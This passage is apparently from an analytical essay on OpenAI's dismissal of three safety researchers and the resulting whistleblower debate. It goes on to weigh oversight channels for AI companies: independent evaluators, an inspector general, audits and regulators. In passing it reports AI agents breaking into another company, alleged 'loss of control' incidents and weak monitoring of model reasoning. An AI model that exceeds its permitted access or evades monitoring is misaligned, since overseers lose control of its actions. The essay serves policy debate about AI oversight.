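Around 1 October, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Both men had been trying to preserve researchers' ability to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. Wang had worked on making the safety case for models and had signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

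The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected that the leaker was Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on METR's report. They found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

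OpenAI said that the three had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. They say that they never received a written explanation, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* sets out the different reasons they say they heard in person:

- Korbak said the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
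- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking any.
- Wang said the only reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to honour its promise to embed evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They denied being The Information's source and argued that the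 article had damaged their own efforts to agree limits with other companies. They also mentioned a rumour that someone had shared a "board-level memo", and said nobody at OpenAI had ever put this allegation to them.

OpenAI answered the next day. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI did not describe that breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private. According to TRT Haber, a spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that the company fully agreed with the letter's recommendations.

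The three fired researchers interpret the same events differently. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports Balesni's claim that the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

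The evidence does not settle who is right. Two facts support OpenAI's side: Signal was not an approved channel, and the company signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, although the three had feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to end that work. In the three's defence, Balesni says he had authorisation to speak to Greenblatt and had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that staff had disagreed about METR's access. The company says Mia Glaese, its vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property, while Korbak says he argued that METR would see too little.

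OpenAI has not published the most important facts: what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, which written rules they broke, and what the further breach was. Because the messages disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them as evidence. Sutskever had an understandable reason for sending his memo about Altman in a disappearing email, and these researchers may have had one too. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But people who bypass an executive may later need a record of what they said.

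The Safety and Security Committee could resolve much of this without publishing anything, which would protect the three researchers' privacy and the company's secrets. It could read the investigation file, hear from the researchers and check whether each had broken a rule that existed at the time. Other employees would then have a reason to believe the committee's conclusion. For now, the only account comes from the managers who dismissed their colleagues, and as Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated against critics would also deny it.

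### Whom a whistleblower can safely tell

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". On the company's account of events, it probably was not doing so in the legal sense. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who explained that existing law generally protects Californian whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company. It does not protect them for telling the press or a private organisation such as METR, and he thought it probably should not.

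There are good reasons for this line. A regulator can demand more evidence, keep a secret and order a company to stop, and it answers to the public for how it uses these powers. A company's own directors have a duty to protect its information. A private group may have no power to act and no duty to keep quiet, and almost anyone could found one and call it a safety organisation. If the law protected every disclosure to such groups, a competitor might learn a company's designs from an employee who meant to warn the public.

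The counterargument is that the protected channels may not work. Two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and by their account the executives let the tests go ahead anyway. A state official may lack the expertise that METR has to understand a warning about how a model reasons. Employees can also find it hard to tell an authorised conversation from a forbidden one, because AI companies now invite groups like METR into their offices. Korbak says that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation.

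A narrower rule might keep most of the benefits. The law could protect an employee who reports a danger to an evaluator given access by the company or approved by a regulator, provided she shares only what the evaluator needs to assess the danger. The evaluator would have to keep the information secret but could pass it to the board or a regulator. The rule would not protect an employee who sent the information to a friend at a nonprofit, even if she meant well.

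Such a rule might not have changed the outcome for these three. They say they never disclosed confidential information to anyone outside the company, so they are not claiming to have blown the whistle to METR. If Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him for concerns he had raised internally, his complaint would be about an internal report, which the law is more likely to protect. A court would still have to find that those concerns were the real reason for his dismissal.

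### Other channels, and who controls them

Alternatives to a briefing from the chief executive include evaluators, whistleblowers, directors who owe nothing to a company's investors, compulsory audits and a permanent inspector general. To compare them, it helps to ask who chooses the information, who pays, who may be told, and what happens if the company refuses.

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, required the Foundation to appoint at least one more director who does not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, notes that Paul Christiano's appointment met this condition about six weeks before the deadline. There are now two such directors out of eleven. They have less reason than their colleagues to worry about investors, but they receive their board papers from the same managers. The agreement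 also requires the Foundation to give the Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources. The scorecard expresses doubt that it has done so, but meeting this condition could do more than adding another director to free the committee from management's summaries.

A stronger check would be an inspector general, a permanent official inside the company with a small staff, who reported to the board and could open any file or question any employee without a manager's permission. This access has to be automatic. Otherwise, executives could keep the inspector general out of a secret project, as the White House kept the National Security Agency's inspector general out of the surveillance programme for its first ten months.

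Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, commits those companies to independent assessments of their safety controls. An auditor can choose which records to sample, but usually within a scope that someone else has set. METR's seven questions show how much that scope affects what an audit can find. An auditor who thoroughly checks whether a company followed its own safety framework may never learn about a danger that the framework does not mention.

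The attorney general's staff are publicly funded, so OpenAI cannot threaten to stop paying them. METR takes no compensation for its assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies supply access and computing credits. The developer would fund most auditors and any inspector general, but they could still be independent if the chief executive did not control the money. At listed American companies, the board's audit committee hires and pays the outside auditor, so managers cannot dismiss the auditor who reviews their accounts. A safety committee could hire evaluators in the same way and set the inspector general's budget for several years at a time.

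An inspector general could tell the board everything, because the information would stay inside the company. The board might do nothing, so her terms of appointment could let her go to a regulator if it did not answer a serious warning within, say, thirty days. Evaluators who publish can inform everyone at once, but only after redaction. A prosecutor can disclose more than either. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A court has yet to test these allegations, but the number would be new to anyone who had relied on the handful of cases that OpenAI had described in public.

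A company that turns away an evaluator under the Accord breaks a promise but not the law, because the Accord is voluntary. Refusing a state-required audit or ignoring a subpoena is illegal. Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI before he sued, and the Federal Trade Commission served similar demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, as *OpenAI Report Card* recounts. These powers are strong, but officials used them after the agents had broken into another company.

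An inspector general could act much sooner. If an engineer refused to show her the log of a dangerous test, she could tell the committee the same day, and the committee could order the engineer to produce the log or suspend the test. She would probably be the most useful of these channels for prevention. The attorney general would still be needed at a company where the board and the chief executive were on the same side.

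### Leaks and dependence

Companies object that every additional reader could leak, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions their fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. They have particular reason to worry about evaluators, whose staff change employers and who may work for several competitors at once. METR, for example, has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

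Ordinary precautions deal with much of this risk. In the summer pilot, the two evaluators had escorts and used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building. OpenAI's November protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Half a dozen evaluators also add little to the risk that the companies already run with their own large staffs, who change jobs freely. Korbak, for example, had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, and Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research.

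Model architecture, the basic design of a model, is especially hard to share with outside evaluators. Anthropic asks employees not to share it with METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. But the dispute at OpenAI was partly about whether a new architecture would make models' reasoning unreadable, so a safety evaluator would most want to know about the design the company was keeping secret. Evaluators can learn some of what they need by testing the design's effects. Apollo plans to examine whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its controls, and it may be able to do this without a full description of the design. Where such tests are not enough, a cleared inspector general could examine the design without taking that information outside the company.

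The second objection is that evaluators will go easy on the companies that admit them. METR's account of its judgement calls shows that the pressure is real. An evaluator that expects to be invited back has an incentive to accept a narrow scope, soften a sentence, or leave a redaction unchallenged. It can also come to share its hosts' assumptions after months of working beside them. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also depended on the cooperation of several companies, because each participant approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.

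So far this dependence has not produced flattering reports. METR published the most alarming account of the Hugging Face intrusion, its pilot with Redwood found holes in OpenAI's monitoring, and its work at Anthropic led many readers to expect faster progress. The larger danger is that a company will stop inviting an evaluator who reports such findings and choose a more agreeable one. Readers would then see a series of reassuring reports and could not know which evaluator might have written a different one.

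The remedy is to take the choice of evaluators away from the managers under review. A board committee could appoint evaluators for fixed terms, and the company could publish the reason whenever it ended an appointment early. Regulators could go further and assign evaluators to companies, as they assign inspectors to banks. METR would no longer need OpenAI's goodwill to return, and could put more effort into questions OpenAI had placed out of scope.
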